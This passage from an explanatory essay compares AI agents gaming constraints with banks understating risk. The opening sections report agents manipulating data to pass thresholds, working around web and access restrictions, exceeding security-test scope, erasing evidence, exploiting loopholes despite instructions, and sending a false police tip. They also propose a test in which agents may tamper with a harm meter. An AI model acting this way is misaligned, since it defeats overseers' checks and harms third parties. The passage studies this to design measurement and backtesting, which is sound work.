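Small changes in context also had a large effect on how often agents manipulated data. In two scenarios, agents checked experimental data against statistical thresholds and wrote a report. They manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a government research grant. A developer who tested only the grant scenario would have thought the agents were honest.

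Li and colleagues built the scenarios to create a conflict and deliberately left loopholes in many of them, so these rates don't estimate how often agents break rules at work. Four language models judged the runs with no human check, but in 96.5% of runs at least three of them agreed on whether a violation had occurred.

Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on which plans are available, instead of as penalties to weigh against reward. A Lagrange multiplier sets such a penalty during training for each measured unit of the limited quantity. Their proposal would remove this penalty, but an agent that treats a limit as absolute can still break it unknowingly if the measurement is wrong.

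### Restrictions on real websites and in security tests

Similar behavior has occurred on systems outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models, some of them on American government websites. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, got past the limits of its web-fetching tool, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and submitted a sensitive form. The agents faced access restrictions and technical barriers, but no numeric budget for harm. Anthropic considers the impact minimal, but it then cut off live web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

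In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. The limit in this case was the scope of a task, which is harder to measure than a cost.

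METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes an examination of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In one case from that work, reported in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code that erased the evidence, which interfered with the record people would have used to check it. In another, an Anthropic model exploited a loophole after being told not to cheat. Futurism reports that the researchers saw no reason for alarm yet, partly because they doubted that the models could hide such behavior on a large scale.

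How AI agents influence people is less well documented. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records, mislabeled a transcript or coached a human intermediary. It presents them as examples developers can use to build measurements, so they show that such behavior can happen but don't measure how often it does.

In ordinary use, working around restrictions seems to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found it in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). But an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task. At 200 per task, that rate could affect up to 2% of tasks, and the monitoring may have missed some cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, in recent tests inside the company's isolation software, no model broke through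 the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but models did use gaps where staff had set up the isolation incorrectly.

### Optimization, confusion and unclear instructions

Some of these failures have little to do with optimization. A Claude model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Filling in a form was arguably part of the assignment, and the exercise's designers should have excluded pages where a false entry could do harm.

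In other cases the agent had false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions.

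METR's results also include ambiguous cases. On one task, o3 often tried to read answers that did not exist, and METR counted this as gaming. On another, models used operations that the instructions prohibited, but METR left these cases out of its count because the models might have forgotten the rule.

Explicit instructions barely helped in METR's experiment, which suggests that unclear instructions were not the main cause. Conflicting instructions also seem to explain little. In Li and colleagues' study, an order to guarantee 50 eligible patients when only 30 exist is contradictory, and an agent might reasonably wonder which part to obey. But over the 473 pairs, agents broke the rules in 34% of cases when the prompt demanded the target and in 29% when it only encouraged it, so the contradictory order accounts for a small part of the problem. Seven of the 11 models with violations also judged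 at least 82% of their own violations to be unethical when the researchers later showed them the record. That rules out simple ignorance of the norm, but the models may not have considered the norm while they were working.

The reported errors nearly always help the agent reach its goal, whereas confusion should sometimes lower its score. This is further evidence against confusion, but it is weaker than it looks, because METR found many of its cases by inspecting unusually high scores, which would miss mistakes that lower a score. When METR's staff read every run in three groups of tasks, they found many more attempts, including many that had failed. For o3, learned optimization remains the best explanation. METR suggests that some models may also have treated the tests as puzzles in which unusual solutions were welcome. Models that recognize a test may behave differently in real use.

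Which remedy will work depends on the cause. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented the police tip but did little to stop o3. Penalizing an agent whenever a monitor catches it could teach it to tamper in ways the monitor misses, so METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fixing them.

### Tests with a numeric budget

Few studies give an agent a number it must not exceed. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) comes close, since some of its scenarios set explicit budgets for a plan. It compares agents under low and high pressure. In a low-pressure example, the agent recognized that it could not finish the task within its constraint and declined. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) uses a similar design, with budget limits, prohibited tools and safety rules. These tests can show whether an agent overspends or rationalizes an exception,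 but they don't directly test whether it would change how its spending is calculated.

For a direct test, researchers would give an agent a budget for measured harm and let it edit the meter in half of the runs. They would record the true harm where the agent couldn't reach it, and repeat the test with tighter budgets. If agents tamper to gain reward, the gap between true and measured harm should widen as the budget tightens, mainly in the runs where they can edit the meter. If they are merely confused, the gap should depend much less on the budget.

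## How common gaming is across banks

Banks provide a rough version of this test. A bank with little capital to spare works under a tighter budget than one with plenty. If banks understate risk to save capital, the gap between actual and reported risk should be widest at banks where capital is scarce. The UBS and JPMorgan cases are not enough to test this, because investigators examined those banks only after enormous losses. A proper test needs data on many banks, including those where nothing went wrong, and a way to tell gaming from honest error.

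### Different results for identical portfolios

One approach is to have every bank run the same positions through its own risk models. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013), 15 internationally active banks did this with hypothetical portfolios. The Committee found significant variation in the results, and found it again in a second exercise that year, which used more complex and realistic positions. The differences typically grew as the positions became more complex.

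Since the positions were the same, the variation must have come from how banks and their supervisors measured risk. But a low result isn't necessarily dishonest. Suppose two banks calculate the one-day 99% VaR of $100 million in shares. One uses the past year of prices, with a daily volatility of 1%, and gets $2.3 million. The other uses four years that include a crisis, with a daily volatility of 1.5%, and gets $3.5 million. The rules allowed both choices, and because the portfolio was hypothetical, a low result didn't reduce a bank's capital requirement. The Basel Committee also cautioned that hypothetical portfolios show how much capital requirements could vary, not how much they vary in practice.

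Honest errors in risk estimates should fall on both sides of the true value and be unrelated to how much a bank gains from a low estimate, whereas gaming should produce low estimates mainly where the bank gains most from them. Federal Reserve Board research on loans shared among nine banks found that their estimates of the probability of default differed substantially, but only a few banks differed from the median consistently in one direction. Disagreement between banks is therefore not enough to show gaming. Close agreement wouldn't prove honesty either, because banks that all understated risk by the same amount would still agree.

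### Reported VaR before, during and after the crisis

Early studies of actual trading found that banks overstated their risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, compared VaR with trading results at six large American banks from 1998 to 2000. VaR was generally too high, although losses larger than VaR came in clusters after Russia's default in August 1998. A simple forecast based on each bank's past trading results was at least as accurate as the bank's own model.

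Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found a more extreme case in Canada. The six largest banks had two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when an accurate 99% VaR would have produced about 74. They estimated that the banks overstated VaR by 19% to 79%. As a rough check, if losses were normally distributed, a level exceeded on two days out of 7,354 would be about 3.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for an accurate 99% VaR, so reported VaR would have been about 50% too high.

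Banks may have been less cautious than they appeared, because most tested their VaR against profits that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading within the day, which VaR isn't meant to cover (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2010). If that extra income averaged 1.1 standard deviations a day, even an accurate VaR would have produced only two exceptions. The extra income can also hide a VaR that is too low.

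Pérignon and colleagues attributed the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to banks' underestimating diversification. Two independent desks that each have a VaR of $10 million have a combined VaR of about $14 million, so a bank that adds the two figures overstates its risk by 41%. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that a bank unsure of its risk also has reason to err upward, because supervisors penalize banks for reporting too little risk but not for reporting too much.

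The financial crisis reversed the pattern. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses data on VaR and exceptions from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. An accurate 99% VaR should produce 0.63 exceptions on average in a quarter of 63 trading days.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
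| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The models' overstatement in calm years offset their understatement in the crisis, so the average for all years, 0.54, made them look accurate.

A model that adapts slowly can produce the same reversal even if nobody is gaming it. Suppose a model estimates daily volatility at 1% from several years of data. If actual volatility is 0.7%, VaR is 43% too high and the bank should expect 0.03 exceptions per quarter. If volatility jumps to 2%, VaR is half of what it should be and the bank should expect 7.7 exceptions per quarter. To find gaming, researchers therefore have to compare banks with different incentives in the same market conditions.

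### Exceptions after a loss of capital

Begley and colleagues tested whether a bank has more exceptions after its equity falls relative to its assets. Exceptions are useful here because their expected number doesn't depend on how much risk a bank takes. If a bank doubles its positions, it should also report twice the VaR, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100. The researchers compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in modeling skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes shocks that hit every bank equally.

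A bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. Added to the 0.63 expected from an accurate model, that makes 1.8 exceptions in 63 days, or about 2.9% of days. With normally distributed profits, this would happen if reported VaR were about 18% below true VaR. Begley and colleagues estimate the gap at about 20%, which would save a bank a fifth of its capital charge for market risk. In 2008 that charge averaged 4.1% of the banks' Tier 1 capital, the core of their loss-absorbing funds. The saving at a typical bank would therefore have been less than 1% of Tier 1 capital, enough to help a bank near its minimum but not to rescue one in serious trouble.

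The effect was stronger when banks had more to gain from reporting a low VaR. It was concentrated in banks with large trading businesses and was almost twice as large after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5%, a drop that makes new capital harder to raise. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman failed, a one-standard-deviation decrease in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

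The main objection is that a hidden exposure could cause both the low equity and the exceptions. A bank with too many mortgage securities would lose capital and keep exceeding its VaR without trying to underreport. UBS, which is in the sample, had up to 25 exceptions in one quarter, and the evidence there points mainly to misjudgment. Begley and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation, and their result held when they controlled for how closely each bank's shares followed mortgage securities and when they left out 2007 or the last quarter of 2008. But when they left out the entire crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, their full comparison no longer showed a clear effect. Banks may have had little reason to underreport in calm years because they had spare capital, or the crisis may have produced the whole relationship by exposing bad models at weak banks.

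Some banks had less to lose from another exception because their recent ones had already made extra scrutiny likely. These banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks still below the regulators' threshold. This comparison adds little evidence of gaming, because it includes only 24 observations above the threshold and a bad model would also cause exceptions quarter after quarter.

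### Loans to the same firm under two sets of rules

Lending data allow a cleaner comparison. From 2007, large German banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of defaulting within a year to set the capital they held against a loan. Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years two banks could lend to the same firm and both estimate this probability, but only one bank's estimate would affect its required capital.

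*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this difference to study 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. For the same firm in the same year, risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined a bank's capital requirement. On average across all loans, lower estimates did not mean safer loans.

| | Estimate determines capital | Estimate does not determine capital |
|---|---|---|
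| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates instead of the models' estimates would have raised required capital on the unsecured part of the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The models ranked borrowers by default risk slightly better than the others did, but they underestimated the overall level of risk.

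Banks with capital ratios below 9.9% understated default rates the most, while banks with ratios above 16.7% gave estimates that were higher than actual default rates. Both groups operated in the same country during the same years, so models that react slowly to a crisis can't easily explain the difference. Weakly capitalized banks also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same firm in the same year, so differences in customers can't fully explain it either.

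Honest banks could still produce some of this bias through the winner's curse. Suppose three banks estimate a firm's probability of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the truth is 2%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business. The records then show an estimate of 1%, although the three banks were right on average. The timing fits this explanation. The understatement was 0.8 to 1 percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, and banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new rules.

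Behn and colleagues reply that a bank that thought a firm was safer should have charged it less. Interest rates were higher on the loans with lower risk estimates, even for the same firm in the same year, so the banks seem to have known about the risk. This is the best evidence of awareness in any of these studies, but the researchers had to infer interest rates from firms' accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The mismatch may instead have arisen because models needed supervisors' approval and so changed slowly, while loan officers could adjust prices freely. The evidence against this explanation is that measured risk matched actual losses less well under a version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

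### Several banks rating one borrower

In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examined syndicated loans, which several banks make together. It compared each bank's estimated probability of default with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter, using data on 15 banks from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

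Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio (Tier 1 capital divided by risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point lower, its estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%. The relationship also held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which makes it less likely that banks with little capital simply worry less about risk. It was stronger for loans to private companies, where a lack of public information leaves more room for judgment. Estimates from banks with less capital also explained their loan prices less well, which suggests that these banks knew things about borrowers that they left out of the estimates.

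Banks might also join only the loans that their models rate as unusually safe. To test this, Plosser and Santos looked at the banks that arranged the loans, because those banks take part for fees and customer relationships as well as interest. The link with capital was even stronger among these banks.

The study measures how much banks' estimates disagree, but without data on later defaults, it cannot show whether weak banks were too optimistic or strong ones too cautious. Some of the banks were also still testing their models, so their estimates did not yet affect required capital. Some disagreement is also genuine. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces differences in such estimates to credit models and private information as well as incentives, and finds that borrowers pay more when banks disagree for these reasons.

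The German and American studies reach opposite conclusions about which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Required capital rises steeply with estimated risk for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Behn and colleagues argue that this makes understatement most attractive for safe borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital, and they find the most understatement there. Plosser and Santos argue that banks have to cut the estimates for risky borrowers further to save the same amount, and they find larger cuts for those borrowers. If the same formula can explain opposite results, neither result is much evidence of gaming. The link between understatement and scarce capital is more convincing because both teams predicted it and found it in the same direction.

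### Choosing a softer VaR model

Most of these studies infer gaming from results, without seeing how banks lowered their figures. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, an article accepted for publication in 2026, examine the modeling choices themselves. They collected the methods that 17 large banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019 and estimated how each choice affected reported VaR:

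- Drawing random scenarios instead of relying only on past price changes raised VaR by at least 10%.
- Scaling up a one-day VaR instead of calculating the ten-day figure directly raised it by at least 13%.
- Using more than the required one year of data raised it by about 50%.

Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make these conservative choices. The less conservative methods rarely caused enough exceptions to bring a penalty. Banks also disclosed 252 larger model changes that their supervisors had approved, and roughly 60% of these lowered required capital, the same direction as JPMorgan's 2012 change. Where there were more supervisors per bank, weak and strong banks chose more similar models. According to the 2026 abstract, banks with a less conservative simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

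The 50% figure is the least certain. Only one bank changed the length of its data during the period, so the estimate comes from comparing banks that may also differ in other ways. Banks with longer data histories also had 38% more exceptions, mainly because of the crisis, when old data from calm years made VaR too low. A choice that raises VaR is therefore not always more accurate, and a bank that avoids it isn't necessarily gaming. The sample also largely overlaps with that of Begley and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence.

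### Misreporting when capital is scarce

The same incentive can explain both why banks are cautious in calm years and why they understate VaR under pressure. Suppose a bank's true one-day VaR is $50 million. Its ten-day VaR is then about $158 million, and the multiplier of three brings its capital charge to $474 million. Understating VaR by 20% would free $95 million of capital. The table shows what that is worth if the bank expects the understatement to cost it $15 million a year in scrutiny and penalties.

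| Bank's position | Annual cost of capital | Annual saving from understating VaR | Saving minus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capital than it needs | No cost for the extra capital | $0 | −$15 million |
| At its minimum, in a calm market | 10% | $9.5 million | −$5.5 million |
| At its minimum, after heavy losses | 30% | $28.5 million | $13.5 million |

Only a bank short of capital gains by understating its risk. A bank with capital to spare can even report too much risk at no cost, and may do so to avoid exceptions. When the budget doesn't bind, its shadow price is zero, so even a small penalty is enough to discourage understatement. The overstatement that Pérignon and colleagues found shows that the banks had little reason to understate risk at the time, but they might still understate it when short of capital.

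The evidence broadly supports this prediction. Banks with less capital reported less risk for the same German firms and the same American loans, chose more lenient VaR models, and had more exceptions during the crisis. The German lending study provides the strongest evidence because it compares estimates for the same borrower, has data on actual defaults, and includes loans for which a low estimate did not reduce the capital requirement. The VaR evidence is weaker because it depends heavily on the crisis.

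None of the studies shows what share of banks game their models. When Begley and colleagues analyzed each bank separately, about 70% had more exceptions when their equity was lower. If equity made no difference, about half would show that pattern by chance, and 11 or more of 16 independent banks would do so about one time in ten. The data provide better evidence of when banks understate risk than of which banks do it on purpose.

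## Checking a risk model against actual losses

Supervisors don't need to know why a bank's VaR is too low in order to penalize it. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), they count the bank's exceptions and raise its capital charge if there are too many. The rule has four steps:

1. At the end of each day, the bank's model forecasts a one-day 99% VaR for the positions the bank then holds.
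2. The bank compares the forecast with the next day's trading result and records any exception.
3. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the most recent 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 on average.
4. The count sets the multiplier that converts VaR into required capital.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
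| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

For a bank with an average ten-day VaR of $100 million, a fifth exception adds $40 million to required capital, and a tenth brings the total increase to $100 million. The capital charge uses ten-day VaR, but the test uses one-day VaR because a large bank's positions change so much in ten days that the forecast and the result would refer to different portfolios.

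### Why the penalty is graded

If each day has the same independent probability p of an exception, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = [250! / (k! (250 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

For an accurate model, p is 0.01, and the probability of zero to four exceptions is 89.2%. The model therefore leaves the green zone through bad luck 10.8% of the time. A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other. If failure required seven or more exceptions, 1.4% of accurate models would fail, but 76% of models with twice the permitted rate would pass.

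The committee therefore made the penalty grow with the strength of the evidence instead of setting a single pass mark. It also tried to match the penalty to the likely error. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. Under a normal distribution, a VaR exceeded at that rate has to rise by about 14% to become a true 99% VaR, and raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 has roughly that effect.

In the yellow zone, a bank must prove that its model is sound to avoid the increase. The committee treats exceptions from missing positions or wrong calculations as the most serious and those from an unexpected burst of volatility as the most excusable. In the red zone, the increase is automatic. The committee allows an exemption after a major shift in markets, but "only under the most extraordinary circumstances."

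### What a low VaR still saves

A bank that understates VaR faces a higher multiplier on average, but the multiplier applies to a smaller VaR figure. The table combines the two effects, assuming daily results are independent and normally distributed.

| Reported VaR as a share of true VaR | Days with an exception | Chance of staying in the green zone | Average multiplier | Average capital charge, compared with an accurate model |
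|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 89% | 3.05 | 100% |
| 88% | 2% | 44% | 3.32 | 96% |
| 81% | 3% | 13% | 3.63 | 96% |
| 71% | 5% | 0.5% | 3.94 | 91% |
| 50% | 12% | Almost zero | 4.00 | 66% |

The multiplier removes most of the gain from a moderate understatement. A bank that reports 81% of its true VaR would save 19% of its capital charge without the rule and saves about 4% with it. But the multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions, so a bank that reports half its true VaR still saves a third of the charge. It also saves four dollars of capital, instead of three, for each further dollar of VaR it hides. The supervisor therefore has to deter large understatements with its power to forbid the use of the model. A bank with 30 exceptions in a year would have trouble justifying the continued use of its model.

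### More data and older data

A longer record would distinguish good models from bad ones more reliably. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, an accurate model should produce 10 exceptions, and one with twice the permitted rate should produce 20. If supervisors intervened at 15, they would wrongly penalize 8% of accurate models and miss 10% of the inaccurate ones, compared with 11% and 44% under the actual rule.

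But a longer record responds more slowly to change. Suppose a model is accurate until the traders move into positions where losses exceed VaR on 5% of days. Each new day that replaces an old one then raises the expected number of exceptions by 0.04. Over a 250-day record, the expected count rises from 2.5 to five after about 63 trading days. Over a 1,000-day record, it rises from ten to 15 after 125 trading days. JPMorgan's credit portfolio tripled in about three months in early 2012, so even the shorter record could have mostly covered a portfolio that no longer existed.

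Old test results remain useful if a bank only changes the size of its portfolio, because VaR changes in proportion, but they become misleading if the bank adds positions that the model measures less accurately. Ju and Pearson's work suggests that traders at their limit have a reason to choose such positions.

Testing each desk separately gives supervisors more data without a longer wait. A desk loses the right to use its model under the Basel Committee's current rules, *Internal models approach*, if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% VaR or more than 30 at 97.5% VaR in a year. These limits are generous, since an accurate model should produce 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions on average, and a desk with exceptions to its 99% VaR on 5% of days would still pass about half the time. The committee probably set the limits this high to reduce false alarms, since a bank with 50 desks runs the test 50 times.

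### What a count leaves out

If VaR is $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $400 million each count as one exception. The 1996 document says supervisors should worry more about the larger loss, but the multiplier doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

A count of exceptions also doesn't show when they happened. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied daily results at five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates statistically compatible with 1%, but nearly all the exceptions came during the crisis. Clustered exceptions are more dangerous than scattered ones because a bank has to absorb the losses before it can raise new capital.

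One test for clustering compares the exception rate on days after an exception with the rate on other days. Suppose a bank has ten exceptions in 1,000 days, and four of them came the day after another one. The exception rate is then 40% after an exception and about 0.6% after any other day. If the ten exceptions had fallen on random days, the chance of four or more such pairs would be less than one in a million. A second test uses the number of days between exceptions, which should average about 100, and can detect clusters even if no two exceptions fall on consecutive days. O'Brien and Szerszen found significant clustering over the full period at all five banks. Neither test would have helped much before the crisis, because there were almost no exceptions to analyze.

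Backtesting is weakest against losses that rarely occur. Suppose a desk sells insurance against an event with a daily probability of 0.05%. The chance of a year without the event is 88%, and if the event happens, the loss counts as a single exception, however large it is. UBS had a clean record for years while it accumulated $50 billion of super senior bonds. According to the Risk.net article *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, the bank then reported 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. Backtesting revealed the problem only once UBS was taking the losses that the test was supposed to help prevent.

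### Which profits and losses to compare

A bank's actual trading profit can include fees, commissions and intraday trading that VaR doesn't cover. Hypothetical profit and loss leaves these out and revalues yesterday's positions at today's prices.

Fee income can hide the fact that a model understates risk. Suppose a bank's daily trading results have a standard deviation of $10 million, so its true 99% VaR is about $23.3 million, but its model reports $20.5 million. Trading losses exceed the reported figure on 2% of days. If the bank also earns a steady $5 million a day in fees, its positions have to lose more than $25.5 million before it records an exception. That happens on only 0.5% of days, so the bank has a 99% chance of staying in the green zone.

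Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, examined the annual reports of the world's 200 largest commercial banks from 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% of the banks said they tested their models on results that excluded both fees and intraday trading. These banks averaged 6.1 exceptions a year, compared with 2.1 at banks that included both. Of the banks that excluded both, 23.5% left the green zone, compared with 10.8% of those that included them. The banks that excluded both were larger and may have differed in other ways, but the difference in exceptions remained after the researchers controlled for size, trading activity, country and year.

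Intraday trading can also add exceptions by making results more volatile. The Spanish bank La Caixa published exception counts for both clean and full results. In 2007 it had eight exceptions on clean results and three on full results. In 2008, when markets were more turbulent, it had five on clean results and nine on full results. A bank that could choose its definition each year could have reported three exceptions for 2007 and five for 2008.

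The current Basel rules remove that choice. Banks must exclude fees from both actual and hypothetical results, count exceptions for each separately, and use the higher count. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid one by omitting data. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that both results are needed because hypothetical results test the model on the positions it was given, while actual results can reveal volatility that the model doesn't capture, including risks from positions that traders open and close within the day. Both results still depend on honest valuations, which JPMorgan's traders did not provide in 2012.

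### Whether the model explains a desk's profits

Exceptions are rare, so most days in a backtest provide little information. The profit-and-loss attribution test, a later addition to the Basel rules, uses every day. It compares a desk's hypothetical profit, calculated with the bank's full pricing systems, to the profit that the simpler risk model produces from that day's market movements. If the risk model omits something important, the two will differ even on quiet days.

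In the earlier example, the model used a single credit spread for both a company's bonds and the insurance against its default. It would show almost no profit or loss on any day, while the desk gained and lost money as the actual bond and insurance spreads diverged. An ordinary backtest might need a year or more to expose this, but comparing the model's daily profit and loss with the desk's would probably expose it in a few months.

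The test compares the two series over 250 days using two statistics. The Spearman correlation compares their rankings of the days from worst to best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, across all levels, between the shares of days on which each series falls below the same level.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 |
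| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 |

A desk in the red zone must calculate its capital with the regulators' standard formula. It can use its own model again only after it reaches the green zone and passes its backtests.

The thresholds allow some understatement of risk. Suppose a risk model reports every gain and loss at 80% of its true size. It still ranks the days perfectly, so the correlation is 1, and for normally distributed profits the second statistic is only about 0.05, which puts the desk in the green zone. Its VaR is 20% too low, so the desk should have about eight exceptions a year, within its limit of 12. But if every desk did this, the bank would have only about a one-in-ten chance of staying in the green zone of the bank-wide backtest.

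The attribution test can't check the probability the model assigns to large market movements, because it gives the model the movements that actually occurred. An error that halves estimated volatility, like the one in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, could pass the attribution test but should soon cause exceptions. The attribution test can detect a risk missing from the model before that risk causes a large loss, provided the risk's price already moves a little from day to day. A super senior bond that a bank carries at an unchanged value for years would pass both tests.

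### The 2007–2009 crisis and March 2020

During the financial crisis, three of the five banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days. The other two had them on about 5% and 10% of days, and 10% is about 25 trading days a year. The banks' models used between one and five years of market data, and updates arrived about a month late on average, so VaR rose only gradually as losses grew. O'Brien and Szerszen also applied a GARCH model, which adjusts quickly to recent volatility, to the banks' past profits. It had fewer exceptions, and they didn't cluster. The GARCH model doesn't identify which positions cause the risk, so it can't replace a bank's own model, but it is a useful benchmark.

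The next severe test was the market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports 57 exceptions at nine of the largest American banks in the first quarter of 2020. This averages 6.3 per bank, about ten times what accurate models should produce in a quarter.

To see whether the models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues applied simpler ones to a portfolio split equally among shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best GARCH model had six exceptions in the same quarter. Two versions of historical simulation had nine each, and a GARCH model with old settings and week-old data had 11. The researchers concluded that the market was mainly responsible. On March 12, for instance, the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, rose by 24.9 points, while its 99th-percentile daily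 move in the 2007–2009 crisis had been about seven points.

The comparison supports their conclusion that the banks' models were no worse than reasonable alternatives, but some banks may still have understated their risk. As Abboud and colleagues acknowledge, banks tend to overstate VaR in calm years, so they should have had fewer exceptions than an unbiased benchmark. An average for nine banks could also hide one bank's poor model.

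Without relief, the exceptions would have raised American banks' required capital by $3.3 billion. Regulators first capped each bank's multiplier at its December 31, 2019 level. After collecting more data, they excluded all exceptions that occurred from March 6 to March 27, 2020. They still counted exceptions outside this window, which mostly came from month-end valuation changes or risks specific to one bank.

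European supervisors reached a similar result in other ways. In Britain, the PRA's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks offset the increase by holding less capital for risks not in VaR. The PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) ended this on September 30. In the euro area, the ECB (2020) lowered another multiplier, which supervisors set to compensate for possible underestimates of risk. Both supervisors canceled a penalty for apparent model error by reducing a separate cushion against model error, although nothing suggested that the banks needed that cushion any less.

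There was a good case for relief. Higher capital charges during a crash can force banks to stop trading and lending when markets most need them. The large American banks also made money overall that month, because gains on new trades more than covered losses on the positions they already held. But relief for everyone also protects banks with bad models, and banks seem most likely to understate risk when capital is scarce, as it often is in a crisis. The penalty will deter them less if they expect supervisors to suspend it at such times. Supervisors could reduce this problem by excusing only the exceptions that a benchmark model would also have had on the same bank's positions.

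### Backtesting an agent's cost model

Developers can run a similar test on an AI agent by comparing the cost its model predicts with the actual cost. The comparison has to use the trained agent's behavior. In the earlier example with 20 actions, the measured costs were right on average across all actions but 0.3 too low for those that passed the check. A developer who tested the cost model before optimization would have found no average error.

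Suppose an agent has a budget of 25 per run, and its cost model predicts an average cost of 22 after training. The developer measures the true cost of 100 new runs and finds that it exceeds the prediction by 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap is

6 ± 1.96 × 15/√100, or about 3.1 to 8.9.

The true average cost is therefore between about 25.1 and 30.9, so the agent is very probably over budget. One hundred runs are enough here because every run provides information about the gap, as in the attribution test.

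The true costs must come from a source other than the cost model, such as human reviewers, physical inspections or logs that the agent can't change. Banks have less trouble with this because they eventually pay their losses in cash.

Rare, severe failures require far more runs. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

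n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed if the plan allows one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
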